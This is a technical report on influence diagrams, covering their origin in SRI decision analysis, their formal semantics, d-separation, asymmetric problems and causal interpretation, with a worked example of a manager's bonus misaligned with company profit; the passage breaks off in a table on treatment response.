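# Influence diagrams and the alignment of an agent's reward with a principal's utility

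## Decision analysis and the origin of influence diagrams

An influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes stand for the decision maker's choices, the uncertain quantities and the outcomes that the decision maker values. Its arrows show how these depend on one another and what the decision maker knows when making each choice. Consultants at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract research organisation in Menlo Park, California, devised influence diagrams in the 1970s. In 2002 Daniel Shapiro and Ross Shachter used them to work out when an artificial agent that maximises its own reward will also serve the person it works for.

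Influence diagrams come from decision analysis, which applies probability theory and numerical measures of preference to practical decisions. INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, credits James Matheson with developing SRI's first decision analysis practice in the mid-1960s and describes Ronald Howard of Stanford University as the father of the field. The SRI group's early applications included Mars missions, electric power and cloud seeding.

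### Options, uncertainties and preferences

A decision analyst needs to know what the decision maker can do, what the decision maker is unsure of, and how much the decision maker would like or dislike each way things could turn out. The first of these is a list of options. The second is a set of probabilities, which in decision analysis usually express somebody's considered judgment and need not be frequencies from data. The third is a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, higher for better. The recommended option is the one with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

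EU(a) = Σₓ P(x | a) · U(a, x)

where a is an option and x runs over the outcomes.

Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy (2011), in *A Review of Representation Issues and Modeling Challenges with Influence Diagrams*, use the example of an electricity company that must decide whether to build a reactor of conventional design, one of advanced design, or none. The advanced design earns more if it works and is likelier to have an accident. In billions of dollars, the two designs compare as follows:

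- Conventional: 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × (−4) = 7.76
- Advanced: 0.66 × 12 + 0.244 × (−6) + 0.096 × (−10) = 5.496

Building nothing earns zero, so the company should build the conventional reactor. This calculation equates utility with money, which is reasonable for a company that can absorb any of these losses. If a $10 billion loss would bankrupt the company, it should assign that outcome a utility far below −10, which would make the advanced design even less attractive.

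### Why decision trees became unwieldy

Before influence diagrams, analysts laid out decision problems as decision trees. Horvitz (2005), in *From the Guest Editor…*, traces the use of branching trees back at least to Blaise Pascal's time. A tree has a fork for every choice and every uncertain event, in the order the decision maker meets them. Each path from the root to a leaf is one complete scenario. To solve the tree, the analyst works backwards from the leaves, taking the average at each uncertain fork and the best branch at each choice.

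The reactor problem becomes a proper decision tree once the company can pay $1 billion to test the advanced design's components before it decides. The result is bad with probability 0.1, good with probability 0.3 and excellent with probability 0.6. An excellent result raises the chance that the advanced reactor works from 0.66 to 0.90 and its expected profit to about $10.04 billion, which beats the conventional design's $7.76 billion. After a bad or good result, the conventional design is still the best choice. The best plan is therefore to test first and build the advanced reactor only if the result is excellent, for an expected profit of 0.4 × 7.76 + 0.6 × 10.04 − 1, or about $8.13 billion.

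Even this small tree requires some arithmetic before the analyst can draw it. An engineer can more naturally judge how likely a sound reactor is to give an excellent test result (0.818 in the example) than how likely a reactor with an excellent result is to be sound. The tree needs the second probability because the company sees the test result first. The analyst calculates it with Bayes' rule, multiplying the 0.66 chance that the reactor is sound by 0.818 to get about 0.54, then dividing by the 0.6 chance of an excellent result to get 0.90. As Bielza and colleagues explain, Howard and Matheson proposed influence diagrams partly to spare analysts this preliminary step.

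The larger problem was size. The reactor tree has 21 leaves, which fit on a page. But a tree with n two-valued variables, where every combination of values can occur, has 2ⁿ leaves, which is 1,024 for ten variables, 1,048,576 for twenty and more than a billion for thirty. The number of judgments grows just as fast. If all n variables are uncertain events, each fork needs one probability, and there are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 forks. With twenty variables, an expert would have to supply more than a million probabilities.

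Most of those numbers would be repeats. If each event depends only on the one just before it, the first event needs one probability and every later event needs two, one for each possible outcome of the previous event, so twenty events need 2 × 20 − 1 = 39 probabilities. The tree still has a million leaves, but large parts of it are identical. Analysts at SRI merged the identical parts, a step they called coalescence. Miller (1974), in *Software Development for Decision Analysis*, a progress report to the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), calls coalescence the key to solving large problems and points out that a Markov process, an unending chain of this kind, would otherwise need an infinitely large tree.

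To merge branches safely, though, an analyst must know which events affect which others, and this is hard to see in a tree. The tree for the twenty-event chain has the same shape as one for a problem in which every event depends on all the earlier ones. Only the numbers on the forks differ. The SRI group found dependence difficult even in small problems; Miller reports that three uncertain variables can be statistically related in 18 different ways.

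### From an intelligence project to a published method

SRI's Decision Analysis Group first used the diagrams in 1973, in a project for the US Defense Intelligence Agency. The group was modelling political conflicts in the Persian Gulf to see whether the subject deserved more intelligence resources and what the agency's information was worth. Matheson, Merkhofer and colleagues (2006), in *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective*, recall that the region presented too many scenarios for a conventional decision tree. According to the history that Bielza and colleagues give, Allen Miller invented a new graphical convention to deal with them, Howard coined the name "influence diagram", and the first paper from the work was classified. That paper was probably the 1974 report on intelligence resource allocation by Warner North, Miller and T. Braunstein, which the 2006 comment cites.

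Published dates for the invention differ by several years. Horvitz places the introduction of the diagrams in the late 1970s, *Influence Diagram Retrospective* (Howard and Matheson, 2005) places the invention in the mid-1970s, and the 2006 comment dates the first use to 1973. The 1973 date deserves some trust because Miller and North co-wrote both the comment and the 1974 intelligence report, but it is a recollection from more than thirty years later. Miller's progress report of November 1974 cites an internal memorandum that Miller wrote that October, titled "Coalescence and Influence Diagrams", so the name was in use by then. The title also ties the diagrams to the problem of shrinking trees.

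A fuller account followed in 1976 in *Development of Automated Aids for Decision Analysis*, a report to DARPA by Miller, Miley Merkhofer, Howard, Matheson and Thomas Rice. It came out of the same contract as the 1974 progress report, with Matheson as principal investigator. The 2006 comment lists Miller as the 1976 report's first author, while the 2005 retrospective lists Howard first.

Most later writers cite a different text as the founding one, Howard and Matheson's paper "Influence Diagrams", but the date given for it varies. The appendix *Influence Diagrams* in the *Handbook of Decision Analysis* gives 1980, Horvitz refers to a technical report of 1981, and the book chapter is dated 1983 in the retrospective and 1984 in the comment. The dates vary because the paper circulated for more than twenty years without appearing in a journal, and readers had to hunt for a copy. Horvitz reprinted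 it in 2005 in the journal *Decision Analysis*, at the head of a two-part special issue on graphical methods.

### One description for people and computers

Howard and Matheson begin *Influence Diagrams* (2005) by arguing that formal descriptions are a bad way to communicate with most people, who have no training in mathematics. They offer the diagram as a single description precise enough for a computer to process and plain enough for people of any technical background to read. According to a 2006 comment by the inventors, the diagrams were originally a way to get smaller, coalesced trees that needed fewer probabilities. The group then found that analysts, experts and policy makers could use them to talk to each other.

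The group had good reason to value that discovery. Miller's 1974 report mentions a review of more than fifty SRI projects, in which the analysts had generally counted structuring the problem among the hardest parts of the work. *Decision Structuring Aid* (Merkhofer, Miller and colleagues, 1977) describes a computer program meant to help naval commanders with this task. The program prompted a staff officer with questions, such as whether any event could increase aircraft losses if the commander chose an air strike, and added the answers to a growing model. That model was a decision tree, so the inventors' colleagues were still using the older form four years after the Persian Gulf project.

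An example from oil exploration suggests how a diagram can make a modeling assumption easier to question. In *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, Shachter describes a standard model of competitive bidding, published in 1956, that contained a mistake that was hard to see in its mathematics. The model assumed that a company that knows its own bid can learn nothing more about the value of a contract from its rivals' bids. But every bid is a separate estimate of the same unknown value, so the winner is likely to have guessed too high, an effect known as the winner's curse. Oil companies overpaid by many millions of dollars for leases on the Gulf Coast before three analysts published the correction in 1971. When the two models are drawn as graphs, their arrows visibly differ. Shachter makes this point with hindsight, and nobody can show that a diagram would have exposed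 the mistake sooner, but a geologist or a manager can at least question an assumption that appears as a missing arrow.

Trees kept one clear advantage over influence diagrams, which is that they easily represent options available only in some scenarios. In the reactor problem, the regulator would refuse a licence for the advanced design after a bad test result, so a tree simply omits that branch. A basic influence diagram can't leave it out. Bielza and colleagues show the usual repair, which adds an artificial "no result" value for the case without a test and a huge penalty for the forbidden choice. Unfolded into a tree, the repaired diagram has 144 scenarios, while the original tree had 21. Much of the later technical work on influence diagrams has gone into reducing this expansion.

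### The dispute over the legacy

The 2005 special issue also carried short assessments of what influence diagrams had achieved, and two of them differ on how much the diagrams affected artificial intelligence (AI). In *The influence of influence diagrams on artificial intelligence* (2005), Craig Boutilier holds that Howard and Matheson's paper had a substantial impact on AI research, both as a model of decision making under uncertainty and in less direct ways. In *Influence Diagrams: Historical and Personal Perspectives* (2005), Pearl finds only a mild influence on automated reasoning and sets out to explain why research centred instead on Bayesian networks, which are graphs of uncertain quantities without decisions or values.

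Pearl's explanation is that a graphical model is useful to a machine for four reasons: it breaks a large set of probabilities into small modules, it can be built systematically, it makes independence between quantities explicit, and it allows efficient calculation. Researchers defined Bayesian networks by these features from the start, whereas the original influence diagrams had no formal theory of them. According to Bielza and colleagues, Pearl also noted that AI researchers had little contact with decision analysts in the early 1980s and built their own theory and tools. He added that econometricians and social scientists, who estimate their numbers from data, saw little use for a method built around an expert's judgment and kept using path diagrams.

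Pearl helped to create Bayesian networks and is hardly a neutral judge, but his argument is specific, and it concerns automated reasoning, a narrower field than the one Boutilier surveys. A program that diagnoses a fault from its symptoms has to update probabilities but may never have to choose anything, so a network without decisions is enough for it. A program that has to act also needs options and utilities, which influence diagrams represented from the beginning. Shachter gives priority to the decision analysts. He traces the idea of factoring a joint probability distribution along the arrows of a graph to Sewall Wright in the 1920s and I. J. Good in the 1960s, and credits the 1976 report and Howard and Matheson's paper with the first full description. Computer scientists learned of it through work that Pearl and others published from 1983 onwards. By 1995, the survey *Decision Analytic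 Networks in Artificial Intelligence* treated influence diagrams and Bayesian networks (also called belief networks) as one family, and as common ground between two fields that had grown apart.

### Principal and agent

In a standard decision analysis, the options, probabilities and utilities all belong to one decision maker, and the analyst only helps work out what follows from them. Delegation divides these roles between a principal, the person for whom the decision is made, and an agent, the person or machine that makes it. In this report, utility means what the principal values, and reward means what the agent maximises.

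An agent chooses the option with the highest expected reward, and the principal's utility enters that calculation only if someone has built it into the reward. The question of alignment is when the agent will still choose what the principal would have wanted.

In the reactor example, a bonus that ignores losses is enough to make a manager's best choice differ from the company's. Suppose the company skips the test and lets a manager choose the design. The manager receives one per cent of any profit and pays nothing towards a loss. The manager's expected bonus is 0.98 × $80 million = $78.4 million for the conventional reactor and 0.66 × $120 million = $79.2 million for the advanced one. A manager who maximises the bonus therefore builds the advanced reactor, which adds $0.8 million to the expected bonus but costs the company about $2.3 billion in expected profit.

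## What the nodes and arcs say

Showing the flaw in the manager's bonus took two sets of calculations. Some conflicts between reward and utility are visible in the graph of the decision before anyone assigns numbers to it. Finding them requires exact rules for what each node and arc means, and a small problem can illustrate most of these rules.

### A delivery problem

This example and its numbers are invented. A delivery vehicle carries one parcel and can take either the motorway or a back road. Traffic on the motorway is light with probability 0.75 and heavy with probability 0.25. The back road is reliably quick, but rough and breaks things.

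| Route and traffic | Chance of arriving on time | Chance of arriving intact |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway, light traffic | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Motorway, heavy traffic | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| Back road, whatever the motorway traffic | 0.95 | 0.7 |

Lateness and damage are independent given the route and the traffic, so a parcel that goes by motorway in light traffic arrives on time and intact with probability 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891. The principal gives a utility of 100 to a parcel that is on time and intact, 60 to one that is late but intact, and 0 to a broken one, whether or not it is late.

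The diagram has five nodes. Route is a rectangle, because somebody chooses it. Traffic, Arrival (on time or late) and Condition (intact or broken) are ovals, because they are uncertain. Utility is a diamond. Five arcs connect them:

- Route → Arrival
- Traffic → Arrival
- Route → Condition
- Arrival → Utility
- Condition → Utility

A second version of the diagram adds a sixth arc, Traffic → Route, which means the vehicle learns the state of the traffic before it chooses a route. All the numbers stay the same, but the vehicle can now choose one route for light traffic and another for heavy.

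### Nodes, arcs and tables

*An efficient mixed-integer linear programming formulation for solving influence diagrams* (Terho, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) gives a current version of the formal definition. An influence diagram is a directed graph without cycles whose nodes fall into three sets: chance nodes C, decision nodes D and value nodes V. Every chance node has a finite list of possible outcomes, and every decision node a finite list of options. A node's parents are the nodes with an arc into it, and its descendants are the nodes reachable from it by following arcs forwards.

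What an arc means depends on the kind of node it enters. Bielza and colleagues use these names:

- **Conditional arcs** enter chance nodes. The chance node has a table with one probability distribution for each combination of its parents' states. Arrival has two parents with two states each, so its table has four rows.
- **Functional arcs** enter value nodes. The value node has a function that gives a number for each combination of its parents' states.
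- **Informational arcs** enter decision nodes. They carry no numbers and show only what the decision maker knows when choosing.

A decision node therefore starts without a table, and a policy fills one in with an option for each combination of the parents' states. In the first version of the delivery problem, Route has no parents, so there are two policies, always taking the motorway and always taking the back road. In the second version, a policy has one entry for light traffic and one for heavy, so there are four policies. With k options and m combinations of observations, there are kᵐ policies.

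Informational arcs, which point into decisions, are the easiest to misread. Shachter points out that they show only what the decision maker will have observed by the time of the decision, although everything in the diagram bears on a good decision. People often misread them as showing what the decision "depends on". In the first delivery diagram, traffic strongly affects which route is better, but Traffic has no arc to Route because the vehicle can't see the traffic. Zhang, Qi and Poole (1993), in *A Computational Theory of Decision Networks*, propose a different convention, in which an arc into a decision means that the information is available and ought to affect the choice. They acknowledge that earlier authors had used these arcs for availability alone, and Shachter and Bielza and colleagues also use them that way.

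When a chance node's parents fully determine its state, analysts commonly draw the node as a double oval and replace its probability table with a function. Diagrams also commonly have several value nodes, which have no children and whose values add up to the total utility. Zhang and colleagues describe an oil prospector whose utility is the sum of test costs, drilling costs, oil sales and gas sales, with the costs counted as negative. The delivery utility doesn't split this way because lateness lowers it by 40 points if the parcel is intact and not at all if the parcel is broken. One value node must therefore have both Arrival and Condition as parents.

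### Cycles, order and memory

No path along the arrows may return to its starting point. For chance nodes, this is because a table giving the probabilities of A for each state of B could contradict a table giving those of B for each state of A. Shachter notes that any joint probability distribution can still be represented without cycles. If prices and quantities affect each other, the modeller can draw a separate pair of nodes for each period, with arcs running forward in time.

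An influence diagram can't have a directed cycle through a decision, because a decision can't depend on its own later effects. One of Shachter's examples concerns a patient with suspected herpes encephalitis who must decide whether to take a drug with serious side effects. The treatment affects whether the patient recovers, so there is a path from the treatment decision to Recovery. An arc back from Recovery to the treatment decision would mean the patient knows whether the treatment has worked before choosing it.

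The standard form also requires a directed path through all the decisions, which fixes their order. It adds a no-forgetting rule, under which the parents of each decision include every earlier decision and everything the decision maker observed before making it. Analysts usually leave these extra arcs undrawn because the rule implies them.

Both requirements suit a single decision maker with a good memory better than they suit an organisation. In Zhang and colleagues' longer version of the oil example, headquarters decides on testing and drilling, while separate departments set the sales policies for oil and gas. Neither department needs to act before the other or know what the other has done.

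Perfect memory also greatly increases the number of possible policies. Bielza and colleagues retell an example from Steffen Lauritzen and Dennis Nilsson, in which a pig breeder tests a pig for a disease in each of three months and decides each time whether to inject a drug. Suppose each test is either positive or negative. By the third decision, a breeder who remembers everything knows three test results and two earlier injection decisions. The policy for that decision therefore needs 2⁵ = 32 entries, and there are 2³² possible policies for it, more than four billion. If the breeder keeps no records and looks only at the current test, the policy has two entries and there are only four possible policies. The best policy without records may be worse than the best one with them, but it is much easier to find.

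Influence diagrams that do not assume perfect memory are called limited memory influence diagrams. They can also represent several agents who act for one principal and cannot communicate. Terho and colleagues now use "influence diagram" for both kinds and treat perfect memory as an optional assumption.

### The joint distribution under a fixed policy

Once someone fixes a policy, every decision node has a table too. Write δ(d | pa(d)) for the entry that equals 1 if the policy δ picks option d when the decision's parents are in state pa(d), and 0 if it doesn't. Without its value nodes, the diagram is now an ordinary Bayesian network, and the probability of a complete scenario s is a product with one factor for each node:

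P_δ(s) = ∏ P(x | pa(x)) · ∏ δ(d | pa(d))

The first product runs over the chance nodes x and the second over the decision nodes d. For the delivery vehicle that sees the traffic, this is

P_δ = P(traffic) · δ(route | traffic) · P(arrival | route, traffic) · P(condition | route)

Under the policy of using the motorway in light traffic and the back road in heavy traffic, the scenario "heavy traffic, back road, on time, intact" has probability 0.25 × 1 × 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.16625. Scenarios that combine heavy traffic with the motorway have probability zero because the policy rules them out. Of the 16 combinations of traffic, route, arrival and condition, 8 are possible under this policy.

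The expected utility of a policy δ is the sum of P_δ(s) · U(s) over all scenarios s, where U(s) is the total from the value nodes. Solving the diagram means finding a policy that maximizes this sum.

The factorisation also reduces the number of probabilities an analyst must supply from fourteen to seven. Without it, the analyst would need the joint probabilities of eight combinations of traffic, arrival and condition for each of the two routes. Each set of eight adds up to 1, so only seven per route are free. With the diagram, the analyst needs one probability for Traffic, four for Arrival and two for Condition.

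### Why a missing arc is the stronger claim

The saving comes from the arcs that the modeller leaves out. A missing arc rules out a dependence, whatever numbers go into the tables. Since Condition has no arc from Traffic, no choice of probabilities can make heavy traffic more damaging to a parcel on a given route. An arc that is present allows a dependence but doesn't require one. Arrival has an arc from Traffic, but in the back-road rows of its table the chance of being on time is 0.95 whether the motorway traffic is light or heavy. If traffic made no difference anywhere in the table, the diagram would still be valid, but the table would have more entries than it needs.

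The exact notion here is conditional irrelevance, which most statisticians call conditional independence. X is irrelevant to Y given Z if

P(Y | Z, X) = P(Y | Z)

so that somebody who already knows Z learns nothing about Y from X. The relation is symmetric in X and Y. Shachter (2013), in *Bayes-Ball*, separates irrelevance that happens to hold for one set of numbers from irrelevance in the graph, which holds for every set of numbers that factorises along its arcs.

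His example is a contest with two coins, in which the player wins a prize if the coins match. The graph has an arc from each coin to the prize. If both coins are fair, seeing the first one land heads leaves the chance of winning at one half, so that coin is irrelevant to the prize despite the arc. But if each coin lands heads with probability 0.6, the chance of winning is 0.6 after a head and 0.4 after a tail. The irrelevance in the fair case therefore depends on the exact probabilities. It can also mislead, because each coin alone is uninformative about the prize but the two together determine it. Irrelevance read from the graph avoids this problem, because if each of two quantities is irrelevant to a third according to the graph, so is the pair.

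Which arcs a modeller can leave out depends on the order in which they consider the quantities. Zhang and colleagues draw the same fire alarm story in two ways. In the first graph, four arcs run from fire and tampering to the alarm, from the alarm to people leaving, and from fire to smoke. If every quantity has two states, this graph needs ten probabilities. The second graph starts with people leaving and works back to fire and tampering, which takes six arcs and thirteen probabilities. Both are legitimate, so an arc between chance nodes need not run from cause to effect. However, graphs that follow causes tend to have fewer arcs and probabilities that are easier to judge.

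### Chains, common causes and common effects

Two quantities with no arc between them can still be informative about each other through a third. The arrows can meet at the middle node in only three ways.

In a chain, the arcs all point in the same direction. Shachter's example is the value of a stock: yesterday's value → today's value → tomorrow's value. Yesterday's value helps to predict tomorrow's, but becomes irrelevant once today's is known.

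In a common-cause structure, both arrows leave the middle node. If someone spins a coin repeatedly and doesn't know how often it tends to land heads, each spin gives them some information about the next. Once they know the coin's true tendency, earlier spins tell them nothing more about later ones. The recoveries of patients who take the same experimental drug have the same structure. A modeller who drew those recoveries as unconnected nodes would be assuming that doctors can't learn anything about later patients from the first ones.

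Route is also a common cause in the delivery problem, since it has arcs to both Arrival and Condition. Suppose the vehicle takes the motorway in light traffic and the back road in heavy traffic, and a dispatcher who knows neither the traffic nor the route hears that the parcel broke. The parcel probably went by the back road (probability 0.075 / 0.0825, or about 0.91), where vehicles are more often on time, so the chance that it arrived on time rises from 0.9125 to about 0.945. A dispatcher who already knew the route would learn nothing from the breakage about whether the parcel arrived on time.

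In a common effect, both arrows enter the middle node, and observing that node has the opposite result. Shachter describes a visitor to a friend's house who starts sneezing and suspects a cold, then notices scratches on the furniture. A cat would explain the scratches, and an allergy to it would explain the sneezing. A cold and an allergy attack were independent before the sneezing started, but now evidence for one is evidence against the other. As an invented example, suppose that each has probability 0.1, that either one always causes sneezing, and that nothing else does. Sneezing then has probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so observing it raises the probability of a cold from 0.1 to 0.1 / 0.19, or about 0.53. If the visitor then confirms the allergy attack, the probability of a cold drops back to 0.1.

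Larger graphs combine these patterns, and d-separation is the general test. Geiger, Verma and Pearl (2013), in *d-Separation*, define it in terms of trails, which are paths that may run along arrows in either direction. A node on a trail is head-to-head if the trail's arrows enter it from both sides. Given a set L of observed nodes, a trail is active if it meets two conditions:

1. Every head-to-head node on the trail is in L or has a descendant in L.
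2. Every other node along the trail is outside L.

Otherwise the trail is blocked. L d-separates X from Y if it blocks every trail between them.

Geiger and colleagues state a theorem about d-separation. If L d-separates X from Y, then X is irrelevant to Y given L under every distribution that factorises along the graph. If it doesn't, X is relevant to Y given L under at least one such distribution. Testing for d-separation therefore finds every irrelevance that the graph alone implies, and their algorithm does this in time proportional to the number of arcs.

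In the sneezing story, the trail from the scratches to the cold is Scratches ← Cat → Allergy → Sneezing ← Cold. It is blocked at Sneezing until the visitor sneezes and active afterwards, so scratched furniture can then be evidence against a cold. If the visitor then sees the cat, the trail is blocked at Cat, and the scratches give no further information about the cold.

The same test shows that the sixth arc connects Traffic to Condition in the delivery problem. Without that arc, the only trail between them is Traffic → Arrival ← Route → Condition, which is blocked at Arrival. (Utility only scores the outcome and plays no part in the test.) The sixth arc adds an active chain, Traffic → Route → Condition. Under the policy of avoiding heavy traffic, the parcel's chance of arriving intact is 0.99 when traffic is light and 0.7 when it is heavy. Traffic itself never damages the parcel, so this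 difference comes entirely from the vehicle's choice of route. Observing Route blocks both trails.

Shachter's Bayes-Ball algorithm performs the test by sending a ball around the graph. The ball starts at the quantity of interest, as if it had come from one of that node's children. At an unobserved chance node, a ball from a child goes on to all the parents and all the children, while a ball from a parent goes on to the children only. At an observed node, a ball from a child stops and a ball from a parent bounces back to all the parents. Nodes that the ball never reaches are irrelevant to the question. For example, if the question is how likely a parcel is to be intact given its route, the ball starts at Condition, reaches Route and stops, so the tables for Traffic and Arrival aren't needed.

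### How a missing arc hid the winner's curse

The bidding model of 1956 includes the value of the contract, the company's own bid and its rivals' bids. Its error was to omit an arc between the value and the rivals' bids. Without that arc, the only trail between them runs through the company's own bid, and knowing that bid blocks the trail. The model therefore implied that a company that knew its own bid had nothing to learn from its rivals' bids.

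In the corrected model of 1971, as Shachter describes it, the value is a common cause of the bids, with one arc to the company's bid and another to the rivals' bids. This model also lacks an arc, the one between the bids, which means that the companies do not collude. The company's bid no longer lies between the value and the rivals' bids, so the rivals' bids are informative about the value, as is the fact that all of them were lower.

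Suppose a lease is worth $100 million and each company independently estimates it at $80 million, $100 million or $120 million with equal probability. Each company's estimate is right on average, but the highest of two estimates averages about $109 million. The highest of five averages about $117 million, because the chance that at least one of the five companies estimates $120 million is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or about 0.87. If all five bid their estimates, the winner overpays by about $17 million on average.

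Thaler (1988) credits three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, E. C. Capen, R. V. Clapp and W. M. Campbell, with first discussing the effect, and describes a classroom version in which a teacher auctions a jar of coins. The average bid will very probably be less than the jar's value, and the winning bid will exceed it. *On Competitive Bidding* tests the engineers' hypothesis with a formal model and finds that it holds much more generally than they had proposed.

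Leaving out a necessary arc is harder to correct than adding an unnecessary one. If the modellers of 1956 had drawn an unnecessary arc between the value and the rivals' bids, they would have had to supply some extra probabilities, from which they might have seen that the arc wasn't needed. Once they had left out a necessary arc, no data they put into the remaining tables could correct the model.

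### When options depend on earlier results

A standard influence diagram has the same nodes, with the same possible states, in every scenario. Many real decisions don't fit this structure. Bielza and colleagues distinguish three ways they can differ from it, all of which occur in the reactor problem. An uncertain event may not arise. If the company builds the advanced reactor, for example, there is no conventional reactor to succeed or fail. An option may disappear, as the advanced design does after a bad test result. The order of events may also vary, since the test result comes before the building decision only if the company pays for the test.

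The decision tree has 21 scenarios. Six involve no test: three outcomes for the advanced reactor, two for the conventional one, and one for building nothing. A good test result adds the same six again, as does an excellent one, but a bad result adds only three because the advanced design is no longer allowed.

In the influence diagram, with the artificial "no result" state added, the table for the test result looks like this:

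| Test result | No test | Test, reactor would succeed | Test, limited accident | Test, major accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0 | 0 | 0.288 | 0.313 |
| Good | 0 | 0.182 | 0.565 | 0.437 |
| Excellent | 0 | 0.818 | 0.147 | 0.250 |
| No result | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

There are now 2 choices about testing, 4 results, 3 choices about building, 3 outcomes for the advanced reactor and 2 for the conventional one, which gives 2 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 144 combinations. Half of these are impossible because they pair a result with no test or a test with no result. Most of the rest distinguish between outcomes of reactors that aren't built.

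The penalty for breaking the licensing rule causes a subtler problem, because it requires a functional arc from the test result to a value node. The arc is there only to enforce the rule, since the company doesn't care about the test result for its own sake. A reader who assumed that every functional arc represents a preference would misunderstand what the company wants.

The remedies fall into a few families. Some keep the graph and change the tables, which Smith, Holtzman and Matheson write as small trees that list only the cases that can occur. Others change the graph. Covaliu and Oliver's sequential decision diagrams show the order of events, with conditions on the arcs, but need an ordinary influence diagram for the probabilities. Sequential valuation networks and sequential influence diagrams put both kinds of information in one diagram, and unconstrained influence diagrams leave the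 order of tests open, which helps a doctor who could run ten tests in any sequence. *Solving Asymmetric Decision Problems with Influence Diagrams* (2013) combines a simple extension of the standard form with a new solution method, while *Representing and Solving Asymmetric Bayesian Decision Problems* (2013) introduces a separate asymmetric influence diagram. A third family handles asymmetry during the calculation. *A symbolic algebra for the computation of expected utilities* (2016) writes expected utility as polynomials, which asymmetries make shorter, and the formulation that Terho and colleagues start from omits every scenario of probability zero. For the reactor, that would reduce the 144 combinations to 66, which is still about three times as many as the tree has.

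## When an arc can be read as a cause

An ordinary influence diagram is enough for choosing among the options drawn in it. It may not show what would happen if someone could act on one of its chance nodes, because an arc between chance nodes need not run from cause to effect. The name "influence diagram" suggests that these arcs are causal. According to *Appendix B* of the *Handbook of Decision Analysis*, Howard came to prefer "relevance diagram" for a graph of uncertainties alone and "decision diagram" for one that also has decisions and values.

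Shachter and Heckerman (2010) recall in *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control* that causality was long "taboo" among decision analysts. They find this ironic, because decision analysis is about choosing how to intervene in the world. Alignment is also a causal question, because it depends on whether an agent's choices can affect what the principal values.

### Reversing an arc

Suppose the delivery vehicle always takes the motorway, so that only Traffic and Arrival matter. In the diagram Traffic → Arrival, traffic is light with probability 0.75, and the parcel is on time with probability 0.9 in light traffic and 0.1 in heavy traffic. Multiplying these gives four joint probabilities:

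| | On time | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Light traffic | 0.675 | 0.075 |
| Heavy traffic | 0.025 | 0.225 |

Bayes' rule lets us reverse the arc to get the diagram Arrival → Traffic. In this diagram, the parcel is on time with probability 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7. Traffic is light with probability 0.675 / 0.7, or about 0.964, if the parcel is on time, and 0.075 / 0.3 = 0.25 if it is late. Multiplying these numbers gives the same table, so no number of delivery records could distinguish the two diagrams. Some algorithms for solving influence diagrams routinely reverse arcs, which is legitimate because the arcs represent relevance.

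The two diagrams give different predictions when their arrows are read as causes. If the authorities kept the motorway clear, the parcel would be on time with probability 0.9, as Traffic → Arrival suggests. If the depot instead guaranteed punctual delivery by sending the parcel by helicopter, motorway traffic would still be light with probability 0.75, because the flight doesn't affect the road. A causal reading of Arrival → Traffic would wrongly put that probability at 0.964.

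### Observing a quantity and controlling it

In Shachter and Heckerman's income tax example, someone who learns that they will owe no tax this year has probably lost their job, but someone who can choose to pay no tax keeps their income and has more to spend.

Another of Shachter and Heckerman's examples is a company that sees a demand forecast before it decides how much stock to hold. A forecast of high demand is welcome, but forcing the forecast to be high wouldn't improve profit, because it would then contain no information. The company should want a forecast that follows actual demand more closely. They use this case to explain the value of control, which is the most a decision maker should pay a hypothetical wizard to choose how a quantity depends on its causes. *Agent Incentives* (2021) later applied the idea to machine learning systems.

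### Unresponsiveness and cause

Heckerman and Shachter (1995), in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, define cause without assuming that the reader already knows what a cause is. They start from Leonard Savage's decision theory, in which a decision maker picks an act without knowing the state of the world. The act and the state together determine every consequence, so all the uncertainty is about the state. Write X[S, d] for the value that X takes in state S if the decision maker chooses d. X is unresponsive to the decision if

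X[S, d₁] = X[S, d₂]

for every possible state S and every pair of options d₁ and d₂. In the delivery problem, Traffic is unresponsive to Route, assuming that one vehicle makes no difference to the motorway. Arrival is responsive.

A quantity that is unresponsive to a decision is also probabilistically independent of it, but an independent quantity can still respond to the decision. In Heckerman and Shachter's example, a player bets on a fair coin. The chance of winning is one half whether the player bets on heads or tails, so a valid influence diagram can leave out the arc from Bet to Win. But however the coin lands, switching the bet would have reversed the result. A missing arc in an ordinary influence diagram therefore doesn't prove that a decision has no effect.

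Causes are defined using a conditional version of unresponsiveness. X is unresponsive to a decision in states limited by a set of quantities Y if, in every possible state, any two options that leave Y the same also leave X the same. The causes of X with respect to the decision are a minimal set Y for which this holds, so dropping any member would make it fail. For example, a doctor recommends for or against a drug, and the patient decides whether to take it. If the recommendation can change the patient's recovery only by changing whether they take the drug, then taking it is a cause of recovery with respect to the recommendation.

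Under this definition, whether something is a cause depends on which decisions the model includes. The patient's genes may strongly affect how well the drug works, but no recommendation changes them, so they aren't a cause of recovery with respect to the recommendation. They can become one if the model also includes a decision about gene therapy, even an imagined one that couldn't be carried out in practice. Heckerman and Shachter admit that this may seem unappealing, but argue that the definition requires people to say which change they have in mind.

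### Howard canonical form

An influence diagram in canonical form meets two requirements:

1. Every chance node that is responsive to the decisions is a descendant of at least one of them.
2. Every chance node that is a descendant of a decision is a deterministic function of its parents.

All the uncertainty is then in nodes that the decisions can't affect. Howard devised the original version, Howard canonical form, to calculate the value of information. Heckerman and Shachter extended it to cover effects that pass through other chance nodes. With one decision and one outcome, as in the case below, the two versions are the same.

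In this case, patients recover with probability 0.49 if treated and 0.21 if untreated, using the rates in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (Dawid and Senn, 2023). The ordinary diagram is Treatment → Recovery, and its table contains those two numbers. It isn't in canonical form, because Recovery responds to the doctor's decision but is still uncertain after it.

The remedy is to add a node, Disposition, that describes how the patient would respond to each option. Heckerman and Shachter call such a node a mapping variable. The new diagram is Treatment → Recovery ← Disposition, and Disposition has four possible states:

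| Disposition | If treated | If untreated | Nobody harmed | Independent outcomes | Most harm possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped | Recovers | Doesn't recover | 0.28 | 0.387 | 0.49 |
| Harmed | Doesn't recover | Recovers | 0 | 0.107 | 0.21 |
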